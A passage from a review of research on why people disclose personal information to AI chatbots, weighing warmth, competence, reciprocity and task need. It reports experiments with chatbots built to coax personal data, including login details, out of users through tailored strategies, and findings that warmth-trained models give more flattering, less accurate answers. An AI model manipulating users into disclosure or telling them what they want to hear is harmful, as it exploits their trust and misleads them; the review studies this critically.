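Zhang and colleagues' main result is that strategies raised the success rate by 205.4 per cent, from a baseline of 20.2 per cent to an average of 61.7 per cent. But the paper also gives the baseline as 32.7 per cent, which would make the increase about 89 per cent. Two other figures also conflict. If the appeal to others worked in 53.5 per cent of conversations, it must have produced an average of at least 0.535 targeted facts per conversation, yet the paper reports 0.31. The study also had only about six people for each combination of its seven chatbots and two kinds of aim. The broad result that strategies helped is more believable than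 any of the percentages.

When the chatbots had no specific target, strategies made less difference to the amount disclosed. People revealed 2.26 facts per conversation when the chatbots used strategies and 1.73 when they didn't, an increase of about 31 per cent. Chatbots told to target login details and similar information obtained some in 43.7 per cent of conversations, but those with no specific target never did.

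Participants didn't seem to blame the chatbots for any of this. Without a specific target, they rated the adaptive chatbot as more trustworthy than the baseline one. In their comments, many described the chatbots as capable and useful, and some as warm or polite. Zhang and colleagues' counts add up to 101 remarks about competent guidance and 28 about empathy and friendliness. One participant thought the questions were there to help the chatbot solve the task. Another found it "hard to refuse the chatbot due to its enthusiastic appearance".

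These remarks are about the experience as a whole, so they don't establish why anyone disclosed anything. But they fit the idea that people give information to an assistant mainly because they think it needs the information to help them. The adaptive chatbot was the best at getting the information it was meant to collect, although some participants found its tone impersonal.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the choice of model made no difference. They varied the model that planned the strategy, but GPT-4o wrote all the replies, so participants always talked to the same model. This finding therefore doesn't really contradict Zhan and colleagues' result for the large model.

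Nobody checked whether the disclosures were true. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but some of the people Zhan and colleagues caught giving false details said the same.

### Disclosing more without noticing

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Google DeepMind in September, describes a much larger experiment on ordinary advice, with no hidden attempt to extract data. In it, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot started afresh each day, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

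The researchers measured disclosure by asking participants how deep and intimate each conversation had been and by using software to count disclosures in the messages. The software counted opinions, feelings and experiences as well as facts, so the counts aren't comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues.

The three groups reported disclosing about equally, but the number of disclosures in their messages differed slightly. Disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.16 per day with the chatbot that started afresh and by about 0.25 per day with the one that remembered. From the first day to the last, that is roughly 0.6 and 1.0 extra disclosures per conversation, compared with an average of a little over three.

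The difference is small, and it comes from an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the two groups' overall averages (3.34 and 3.04) also fell just short of significance. If the effect is real, people gradually disclosed more to the chatbot with a memory without being aware of it. A questionnaire would have missed this, even one about that day's conversations.

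Judgements of warmth and competence, which are central to the SCM, don't explain the difference. Participants found the chatbots more competent and felt closer to them as the days went by, but at the same pace in all three groups. Personalisation didn't make the chatbots seem friendlier or kinder either. Memory may work more directly, by letting a conversation pick up where the last one stopped, so that someone who has already explained who her sister is can go straight to what her sister did this week.

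In all three groups, disclosure, closeness and perceived competence rose together. Akbulut and colleagues say their study can't establish that people disclosed more because they felt closer. Disclosing may just as well have made people feel closer, or both may have come from getting used to the chatbot.

### Reciprocity

If people respond to a chatbot's disclosures as they do to each other's, a chatbot could get them to reveal more by talking about itself, whether or not they think it is warm. Youngme Moon reported in 2000 that people revealed more to a computer that had first revealed something to them, and later studies with chatbots found similar results. But according to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the benefit depends on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

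Oh and colleagues tested this with conversations about careers, 170 of which they analysed. One chatbot had no persona. A second made brief, general remarks about itself, such as saying it had felt that way too. A third had an invented life story that matched the user's worry, so a computer science student anxious about finding work might talk to a "junior researcher" who had once had the same trouble. Participants picked this character from five options.

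A language model then rated how personal each message was. The table shows how often users replied with something deeply personal, depending on what the chatbot had just said.

| Chatbot | After a deeply personal message | After any other message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | Too few to tell | 37.7% | – |
| General remarks | 42.5% | 45.4% | −2.9 points |
| Matching life story | 62.0% | 24.9% | +37.1 points |

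Users did not disclose more when the chatbot made general remarks about itself, but they seemed to disclose much more when it told a matching story. However, the middle column shows that when the chatbot with the life story said something less personal, its users opened up less often than users of the chatbot with no persona. The story may therefore have had more effect on when people confided than on how much they confided. To exceed the 37.7 per cent overall for the chatbot with no persona, the chatbot with the life story would have had to say something deeply personal in more than about a third of its messages.

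Oh and colleagues also did not control when the chatbot talked about itself. It may have done so when the conversation had already turned personal, in which case the user might have opened up anyway. A proper test would make the chatbot talk about itself at random moments.

Reciprocity also doesn't explain Zhan and colleagues' results well. Their reciprocal chatbot, which told stories, collected fewer facts than the two that told none. But its stories were about other people, and some participants found them artificial, so they may have been closer to the general remarks than to a matching life story. Reciprocity could still explain why people lied to it less, because it feels worse to lie to someone who has been kind to you than to someone who is interrogating you.

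### Freedom from judgement

The other main rival to the warmth explanation is that people may confide in a machine because it isn't a person and can't think less of them. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose than those who believed a human was controlling it. Annabell Ho and colleagues found in 2018 that people benefited about equally from talking about their feelings whether they believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person, so a human listener wasn't necessary for that benefit.

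If freedom from judgement is what leads people to disclose, making an assistant seem more human could reduce disclosure. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues tested something close to this in 2025. They had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals, introducing one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant.

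People wrote more to Sam, felt that they had disclosed more, and found Sam more comforting. This is the opposite of what freedom from judgement predicts, but the experiment is a weak test of that prediction because most participants suspected that Sam was also a chatbot, and so had little reason to fear Sam's opinion. People did express stronger emotions to D12, which fits the prediction better.

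The ratings also don't fit well with the idea that warmth increases disclosure. Participants found D12 slightly friendlier, yet wrote less to it, and they trusted the two about equally. These results are weak evidence, because only 22 people took part and the measure was based on word count, even though a long answer about a running routine can reveal less than "I'm on antidepressants".

Akbulut and colleagues' participants fit the idea better. After five days, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. That could be because a chatbot doesn't judge, or because it is free, patient and available at any hour.

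Freedom from judgement can't be enough to get people to disclose things, because a web form doesn't judge anyone either, and three quarters of the people who saw Zhan and colleagues' form left it blank. It might make people less reluctant, but they still need a reason to disclose something.

### An experiment that would separate warmth from competence

None of these experiments both varied warmth and competence separately and counted what people disclosed. Kadambi and colleagues showed how to vary the two traits separately, and Zhan and colleagues showed how to count disclosures. Pizzi and colleagues came close with their shopping chatbots, but didn't analyse what customers typed.

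An experiment that combined the two would need all the chatbots to request the same facts in the same order, so that a difference in the count could only come from the users. Some questions should cover things the researchers already know, such as age or employment, so that they can tell who is lying. The warm chatbots should promise confidentiality only if the cold ones do too. The researchers would also need to score the accuracy of the chatbots' answers, because a chatbot told to be incompetent might merely sound unsure, while one told to be competent might be confidently wrong.

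The most interesting comparison would be between two chatbots that give the same wrong pension advice, one in a friendly voice and one in a neutral voice. If the warehouse clerk tells the friendly chatbot her real salary but gives the neutral one a false salary, or none, the difference is due to warmth alone.

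## Interviews, surveys and long-term use

The people in these experiments talked to a researcher's chatbot for a few minutes, or at most now and then over a few weeks. In ordinary life, many people have used the same assistant for years and decide for themselves what to discuss with it. Saved conversations, questionnaires and interviews give a better picture than experiments of what such people disclose, but a worse picture of why, because nobody varied the assistant's warmth or competence.

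### What people tell ChatGPT

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Using a language model to classify the 1.24 million messages, they found personal information in 34.5 per cent of them. The median user first disclosed personal information within the first 14 per cent of their history.

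The volunteers had written roughly a thousand messages each on average, so 14 per cent of the way through is about 140 messages before the first disclosure. If a third of everyone's messages contained personal information from the start, the first such message would usually come within the first three or four. Disclosures therefore probably come in bursts, when someone has a problem that involves personal details, or else mostly from certain users.

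Health is a common reason for sharing personal information with AI assistants. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) covers 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, and about 21 per cent of them contained explicit personal health information. Users regularly gave their age, gender or occupation to give context for a health or fitness question. Most of these disclosures were fairly mild. Even in Brazil, where users took the most risks, only 5.5 per cent of conversations fell into the top risk levels.

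Disclosure also seems to grow with time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories that 300 people in the United States and Europe donated, which contain 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Over that period, personal disclosures became more common and more varied. People also increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion, and ChatGPT became about twice as likely to talk about itself as if it were human.

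Warmth is only one possible explanation for this, because a lot else changed at the same time. The models improved, and people brought them more questions about physical and mental health. ChatGPT also steered conversations more. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent. The researchers had no control over what ChatGPT asked, so they can't separate the effect of its warmth from the effect of its persistent prompting.

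A big advantage of donated histories is that people wrote most of the messages before they knew a researcher would read them. But people with embarrassing histories may not donate them. Karnam and colleagues also accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so their sample leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT, disliked it and left.

People also reveal things without meaning to. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then used a language model to predict such facts from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect. The model relied heavily on stereotypes and misclassified half of the women as men. Users who distrust an assistant can choose not to mention their nationality, but they can't easily keep their writing from revealing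 it.

### What people say they share

People sound much more guarded in surveys. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 chatbot users in the United States how comfortable they were sharing personal information with chatbots and which kinds they were most hesitant to share. The average comfort rating was 2.18 out of 5.

| Information | Hesitant to share it |
|---|---|
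| Credit card number | 94.8% |
| Social security number | 91.4% |
| Phone number | 82.8% |
| Postal address | 80.5% |
| Medical information | 70.0% |
| Income | 28.8% |
| Religion | 18.7% |
| Education | 10.9% |

Apart from medical information, people mainly protect details that a stranger could use to find or rob them. *AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in behaviour, based on a larger survey of 422 people, some of whom didn't use chatbots. Users said they rarely shared identifiers or account details, but often shared information about their lifestyle, health, standard of living and opinions.

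The surveys disagree most about health information. Seven in ten of Gumusel and colleagues' respondents were hesitant to share medical information, but Zufferey and colleagues' users often shared health information, and such information appears in about a fifth of the ChatGPT conversations. The figures come from different people in different countries, so they don't measure how far anyone's behavior departs from their stated views.

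Surveys also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Many respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) said they discussed sensitive topics with ChatGPT despite privacy concerns. But they reported much less sexual role-play, creative work and programming than studies of actual chatbot conversations have found. Some of this gap could come from differences between the samples, such as how many people in each write code. But if embarrassment is part of the reason, surveys will miss some of the most intimate disclosures, which are the ones a warm persona seems most likely to encourage.

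### Task need, habit and resignation

The simplest explanation for this disclosure is that people want help and the assistant needs information to give it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students think aloud as they used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers, and nobody told the students that the study was about privacy.

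Eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about it, and shared most of the sensitive information in the documents. Of the other two, one left out some details and one barely used the chatbot. In a second session, a panel interrupted the students before they sent a message, showed them the sensitive items and let them remove or disguise them. Eight students used the panel on at least some items.

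The students most often explained their choices in terms of whether the chatbot needed the information. They kept names when a summary would make no sense without them, and removed birth dates that had nothing to do with the question. One was relieved that removing details hadn't spoiled an answer, and didn't want the chatbot to "lose accuracy in just protecting my own personal information".

Under privacy calculus theory, these students were trading some privacy for a better answer. That trade may require only a modest belief in the assistant's competence. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is good enough to search a contract will paste in the contract, and believing ChatGPT was brilliant wouldn't lead her to paste in more of it. Task need could therefore explain a lot of disclosure even if small differences in perceived competence explain very little.

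The study probably exaggerates how careless people are. The researchers invented the data and encouraged the students to treat it as real, but nobody's own social security number was at risk. The tasks also required the students to work with documents full of personal details.

Habit also affects what people disclose. One student said that he usually just pastes information into a chatbot when he wants something done. Zufferey and colleagues found that people who also ran a language model on their own computer shared more with online services than other users. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses data from the survey, suggests that such people feel more in control, but a local model does not protect what they send to online services. Zufferey and colleagues also report that these people used the online services more often and for more purposes, which is a simpler explanation for why they shared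 more.

Some users may have given up on privacy. Gumusel and colleagues' respondents used chatbots even though they seldom read privacy policies and doubted that chatbots handled their data responsibly (1.98 out of 5). Resignation can't explain much by itself, because it removes a reason to withhold information but doesn't give users a reason to disclose it. It also has limits, since half of the users in Zufferey and colleagues' survey said they would stop using chatbots for privacy reasons, such as a data leak.

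People sometimes disclose for emotional rather than practical reasons. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described typing "a long brain dump" to ChatGPT when overwhelmed, including fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. Another student didn't confide in chatbots, but said this was because they had never felt the need, not because they were cautious. Neither explanation depends on ChatGPT seeming especially warm, although a cold reply might well have put the first student off.

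### Empathy, with and without help

Interviewers can ask users directly whether a chatbot's manner makes a difference. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. All of them used ChatGPT and had at some point felt that a chatbot showed empathy. The researchers grouped the participants' descriptions of empathy into five parts.

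| Part of empathy | What it meant | Did participants find it in chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasping someone's thoughts, situation and feelings | Yes |
| Resonating | Feeling the same emotion | No |
| Caring | Being truly concerned about someone | No |
| Expressing | Showing support through words and tone | Yes |
| Helping | Giving practical advice, or disagreeing when necessary | Yes |

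Almost all participants considered a chatbot's empathy a programmed imitation, but almost all said they shared more when they perceived it. Some had told a chatbot about grief or trauma. One participant felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot recognised the unstated reasons for a feeling, and became more willing to explain past events. Others said that apparent interest built trust, or that a companionable tone made them less guarded. A few assumed that a chatbot designed for empathy would also protect their data better.

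One participant found it easier to tell ChatGPT embarrassing things because it was only a program, which supports the idea that people value freedom from judgement. But another wanted a human element and said they would be less open about trauma with a chatbot that seemed robotic.

Warmth may not explain all of this. Expressing support is warm, but helping is closer to competence, and understanding involves some of both. One participant praised a chatbot's advice as better informed than a good friend's. When people say they disclose more to an empathetic chatbot, they may partly mean that they disclose more to one that is perceptive and useful.

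Participants reacted differently when chatbots offered sympathy instead of help. A few described chatbots that had failed at a task and then responded to the user's irritation rather than the problem. One said this "feels manipulative" because the chatbot skipped over its own errors. Another also felt slightly manipulated and said it would make them less open. Most participants also wanted little or no empathy when they were looking up facts, solving problems or working.

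These accounts suggest that warmth needs competence, consistent with the earlier prediction that neither quality increases disclosure without the other. But in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth raised trust about as much in an incompetent chatbot as in a competent one. This may be because kindness from a mediocre chatbot can still look like goodwill, while kindness offered instead of an answer looks like a way to keep the customer quiet.

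The evidence for this is thin, however. The researchers define "a few" as fewer than a quarter of the participants, so at most five people. Their suspicion also depended on noticing the failure, so a warm assistant may only need to appear competent to avoid suspicion. If an assistant refuses to calculate the clerk's pension and tells her how stressful money can be, she will know that she hasn't had an answer, but the experiments on checking answers suggest that she probably won't notice the error if it kindly gives her the wrong figure.

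The choice of participants also limits the main finding, because Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot and didn't hear from those who tell chatbots everything without feeling any. Participants also had to remember what they had shared and guess what they would otherwise have kept back. Disclosure can be a cause of felt empathy as well as a result of it. One woman valued a chatbot's understanding of her grief for her father, but it showed that understanding partly by recalling what she had told it before, so she had to confide in it first.

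### Trusting the companion but not the company

Anyone who confides in an assistant is dealing with both a persona and a company. Chiu and Foote (2026) describe this using a distinction that the communication researcher Philipp Masur drew for social media. Horizontal privacy concerns what other people in a conversation learn and might do with it, while vertical privacy concerns the companies and governments that can access the data. On social media, a friend and the platform are separate, but an AI companion is part of the platform, so every message to the companion also goes to the platform.

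Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, mostly Replika. These users worried little about horizontal privacy (privacy from other people), since a chatbot has no contact with their friends and can't pass on to them what it is told. Several found it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a person. The users discussed their mental health, families and finances with it, and many said they disclosed more as they got to know it.

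Their opinions of the companies were more divided. Some trusted the company, some were suspicious, and some had decided that their data didn't matter much or that there was nothing they could do. Several worried more about the company losing their data than about it having too much, because losing it would make their companion forget them.

Many protected themselves without becoming less intimate. Four used false names, four kept back photographs, and others withheld their full names or used a separate email address. One felt safe sharing any text because it could not "really be traced back to me", unlike a photograph of a face. (Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that text gives away more than this user supposed.)

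This kind of caution makes disclosure hard to count. Someone who gives a false name but truthfully describes a failing marriage has still revealed a great deal. The false details that Zhan and colleagues found people giving may sometimes have been a similar precaution. Such caution also suggests that warmth affects the disclosure of some kinds of information more than others. A likeable persona may get people to talk about their feelings, but it gives them little reason to hand over an identity number, which the companion users treated as a matter between themselves and the company.

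Pizzi and colleagues' model, in which a likeable chatbot makes people trust the company behind it, doesn't fit these users very well. Many trusted the companion but doubted the company. They had used companions for some time and had thought about the difference between the two, whereas Pizzi and colleagues' customers had just encountered a chatbot on a shopping site.

Many participants were more careful with general assistants such as ChatGPT than with companions. One said that a companion seemed like a person, while ChatGPT was a "very intelligent box that I put information into". This description closely fits competence without warmth, and it is some of the best interview evidence that warmth matters. But participants may also have been more open with companions because companions remember more of what users say, and because people go to them to talk about themselves. Since Chiu and Foote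 recruited people who already used companions, partly through a Replika forum, they heard little from those who had found a companion's friendliness off-putting and stopped using it.

### A month with a new chatbot

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI about how they saw their companion, how they felt about it and how much they told it. Then 110 of them began weekly chats with a new chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was instructed to listen and respond as an AI companion but had no special personality or appearance.

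The researchers expected people's view of a companion to affect how much it felt like a friend, which would in turn affect what they disclosed. They measured this feeling of friendship with a scale for parasocial interaction, the one-sided bond viewers can form with a television presenter. In the survey, each extra point of friendship on a seven-point scale was associated with about 0.53 points more in the amount people said they disclosed and 0.57 points more in its depth, or intimacy. In the table, these figures are multiplied by those linking people's view of the companion to friendship.

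| How users saw the companion | Link with friendship | Implied link with amount | Implied link with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to think, plan and communicate | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Alive | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Human-like | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Having its own personality and motives | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Intelligent | No reliable link | – | – |

Seeing the companion as a person had only a weak link with disclosure by this route. What the researchers call agency, the first row of the table, had the strongest link. The agency scale covers more than competence, since it also includes recognising emotions and having morals, which are closer to warmth. Intelligence, the purest measure of competence in the table, had no reliable link with friendship once the other views were taken into account.

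As in the earlier mediation analyses, a general fondness for chatbots could produce these links. That may be why nearly all of the 840 chains that Hwang and colleagues tested were significant. The only exceptions were those that involved how positive or negative the disclosures were. About half of the chains remained significant when the researchers reversed the middle steps, so that disclosure came before friendship.

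The weekly chats are more informative because they show whether friendship and disclosure changed together. The averages below are on seven-point scales, and those in the first column come from the full survey.

| Rating | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 4.71 | 4.28 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 4.18 |
| Amount disclosed | 4.73 | 4.41 | 4.24 | 4.33 | 4.53 |
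| Depth of disclosure | 4.66 | 3.81 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| Honesty | 5.41 | 5.70 | 5.70 | 5.60 | 5.64 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, the depth of disclosure rose by 0.36 points while friendship fell by 0.10. On average, people told the new chatbot more intimate things without coming to see it as more of a friend. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and those who had engaged less with the chatbot were more likely to drop out. Their leaving could have raised the average depth, but it should have raised average friendship too. Hwang and colleagues describe depth as moving away from its level with people's own companions, but in their figures the gap shrinks from 0.96 to 0.54.

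Participants also carried their habits over from one chatbot to the other. Those who rated their disclosures to their own companion one point deeper than other participants did also tended to rate their disclosures to the new chatbot about half a point deeper. The new chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, so this difference came from the users. All of these figures are participants' own estimates. More than half of the participants shared chat records from their own companions, but the researchers used these to confirm that participants had a companion, not to count what they had told it.

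## Where the model's assumptions fail for language models

Psychologists built the SCM to explain how people judge other people. It assumes that someone's warmth reveals something about their intentions, that the person being judged is also the one who could help or harm the judge, that warmth and competence are separate qualities, and that the judge is human. All of these assumptions are doubtful for language models.

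The stereotype content model can be defended on the grounds that it describes perceptions, which needn't be correct. Fiske and colleagues never claimed that elderly people are incompetent, only that Americans tend to see them that way. Likewise, people may confide in a friendly assistant because it seems kind, whether or not its kindness means anything. This defense holds as long as users don't notice that they have misjudged the assistant. It is weaker once they have a reason to notice, and it fails when the perceiver isn't human.

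### Warmth that costs nothing

Among people, warmth carries some information about intent because it takes effort to fake for long. A colleague who dislikes you can be charming at a party, but will probably slip up over several years. Warmth also takes time, since listening to someone's troubles can take an evening. An operator needs little of either, because one sentence in a system prompt can make an assistant friendly to every user at once.

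Training a model to be warm also takes little data and computing power. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used only 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning, then trained five language models on the rewritten versions. The models' warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. A single server with two or three graphics processors was enough for four of the five models.

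The warmth score that Ibrahim and colleagues used has little to do with intent. It comes from *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) and compares how well a text fits after phrases such as "The friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said". A reply can score highly because it sounds like something a friend would write, although no friendship exists. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the replies, and these raters too found the retrained models warmer.

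A little probability shows what a user can learn from a warm persona. Suppose a share r of operators handle personal data responsibly. Of these, a share g use a warm persona, while among the irresponsible operators the share is h. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a warm assistant has a responsible operator is:

rg / (rg + (1 − r)h)

The figures below are invented, and r is 0.8 throughout.

| Responsible operators with a warm persona (g) | Irresponsible operators with a warm persona (h) | Chance that a warm assistant's operator is responsible |
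|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 70% | 95% | 75% |

If irresponsible operators found warmth hard to fake, a warm persona would raise the chance from 80 to 89 per cent. If all operators can produce warmth equally easily, the chance stays at 80 per cent. Warmth could even be a slight warning sign if operators who want personal data have more reason to be charming. Nobody knows the values of g and h, but the sympathetic chatbot that Zhan and colleagues built to collect personal details shows that h isn't zero.

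Operators can also change a persona overnight. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. Someone who used ChatGPT before, during and after that update met different degrees of warmth from the same company. She would probably have been wrong to read either change as a change in intentions.

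In the SCM, people can judge intent by whether their interests conflict with the other party's, which is a better cue than manner. For an assistant, this depends on how the operator makes money and what it does with the conversations. But few people read the privacy policies that contain these facts, while users see the friendly tone in every reply.

The evidence supports the defender's reply fairly well on this point. Most of Cao and colleagues' interviewees said that a chatbot's empathy made them share more even though they thought it was programmed, so some people still respond to warmth when they know it is easy to produce.

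### Judging the persona while the company gets the data

The SCM assumes a single target, so that whoever people judge is also the one who might hurt them, as when they meet a stranger. That assumption fails when the clerk uses an assistant, because she judges a persona, while the operator stores her salary and decides who sees it.

*Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) reports two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 participants. People trusted a company less when they told something to its AI than when they told it to a human employee.

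In one pilot study, 400 Americans imagined phoning an internet provider. They rated an AI representative much colder than a human one (3.29 against 4.96 out of 7) and somewhat less competent (4.61 against 5.23). Wu and colleagues' participants rated language models more favorably, perhaps because people in the pilot pictured an automated phone line. Pilot participants who imagined giving their contact details also expected the AI to share those details with more people than a human would (3.68 against 2.89 on a seven-point scale).

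To explain the loss of trust, Lefkeli and colleagues argue that people don't regard an AI as a social being, so they assume that humans behind it will see their information. Expecting a larger audience makes them feel more exploited, which lowers their trust in the company. In an experiment with 301 people, the AI raised the expected audience by 0.58 points. Each point of expected audience was associated with 0.72 points more exploitation, and each point of exploitation with 0.38 points less trust. Multiplied together, these links account for 0.16 of the 0.50-point fall in trust. The last two links are correlations, as is usual in mediation analysis, so other factors could explain them.

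The researchers also spent five days running Google adverts for an invented financial firm. One version invited people to share financial information with "our people", and the other with "our AI". People clicked on 1.97 per cent of the human adverts and 0.88 per cent of the AI ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the campaign produced only 31 clicks, and clicking on an advert does not show that someone would disclose financial information.

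Their most useful experiment for the SCM involved an invented dating app that would ask new users 40 questions. The matchmaker was a human expert, an AI with a human-like picture or an AI with a plain one. Before seeing the app, half of the 297 participants recalled a time when they had shared information with a company, and the others recalled a time when they had done so and felt exploited. The table shows participants' trust in the company behind the app.

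| What participants recalled | Plain AI | Human-like AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | 3.27 | 4.48 | 4.39 |
| Sharing information and feeling exploited | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.57 |

A human-like picture raised trust in the company by 1.21 points among people who hadn't just thought about exploitation, although it gave no information about what the company would do with their answers. It made no significant difference among people who had. An impression of the persona thus seems to carry over to the company mainly when the user isn't thinking about the company. This may be why it carried over in Pizzi and colleagues' model of online shoppers, but not for many of the companion users Chiu and Foote interviewed.

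The earlier formula for disclosure can take this into account with one more term:

D = a + bW + cC + eO

Here O is the user's trust in the operator, and e is the extra disclosure from each point of that trust. If one more point of warmth also raises trust in the operator by t points, its total effect on disclosure becomes b + cs + et. On Lefkeli and colleagues' evidence, t could be large for a user who takes the company for granted and close to zero for one who has just read about a data leak. A persona's effect on the same user would then vary from one day to another.

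Information about the operator had its own effect on trust. In another experiment, 484 people imagined telling a financial adviser about their savings. When the company said the call was encrypted and it wouldn't share the details, trust in the company rose from 3.96 to 4.66 among people who imagined an AI adviser. The gap between the AI and a human adviser shrank by about half, from 0.89 to 0.43 points. A company can therefore win trust by promising to protect data, without changing the persona, though few customers could check whether it kept the promise.

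None of this shows that people tell an AI less, since most of Lefkeli and colleagues' participants only imagined having disclosed something and then rated the company. The researchers also list several studies in which people revealed more to a machine than to a person because a machine wouldn't judge them. People could well tell the machine more while trusting its owner less, and a theory with a single target can't represent both.

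### Training for warmth can reduce accuracy

The SCM treats warmth and competence as separate dimensions, so a designer should in principle be able to change one without changing the other. But even measuring them separately is difficult in text. *HumT DumT* gave up on measuring competence directly because competence couldn't be distinguished from the topic of the conversation, and measured social status instead.

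A more serious problem is that making a model warmer can make it less accurate, as Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one model each from Mistral and Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave each original model and its warm version four sets of questions, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

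The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth fine-tuning raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medicine and 4.9 for general knowledge. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question, as a user might in a real conversation. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

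| What the message contained | Extra errors of the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Suppose the clerk tells a warm assistant that her back is making her miserable and that she thinks she can draw her pension early without losing anything. If she is wrong, her message combines an expressed feeling with a false belief, the two things that widened the gap most. This is a problem for the privacy calculus because telling a warm model how she feels may make the answer worse, even though details such as her age should still improve it.

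Ibrahim and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by counting wrong answers, which users may not notice, whereas the compensation effect concerns how competent a model seems. Kadambi and colleagues found that people rated a warmer chatbot slightly more competent, so warmth could raise perceived competence while lowering actual competence. Compensation would protect users in this situation by making them trust friendly answers less, whereas a halo leaves them exposed. The experiments on checking give little reason to think that users would catch the mistakes.

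It also creates a problem for disclosure experiments. A researcher who means only to make a chatbot warmer may also make it less accurate. Unless the researcher scores the answers for accuracy, they can't tell whether a drop in disclosure came from the warmth or the mistakes.

### Is warmth really to blame?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether such damage explained the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who relied on these tests would therefore have seen little wrong. The warm models gave shorter replies, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

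The most important check was to train three of the larger models on the same conversations, but with replies that GPT-4o had made direct, concise and unemotional. The change in these cold models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, depending on the model and test condition. Since similar training had not made the cold models similarly less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warmth probably caused the warm models' loss of accuracy.

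Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the right comparison is with the same conversations in their original wording, neither warmed nor cooled. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table averages their results across the three models on the knowledge tests that both teams used.

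| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount with or without the added warmth. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the long training conversations and the single-question tests. When they trained the models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests, most of the loss disappeared, even with warm replies.

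The two results are hard to reconcile completely, but the teams used different controls on different models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and only their smallest model lost general knowledge. Training on almost any conversations may damage a small model so much that the effect of tone is hard to see. The larger models may also have learned to answer directly from the cold rewrites, which would have hidden some of the damage from training. Training large models on the original replies would help settle the matter.

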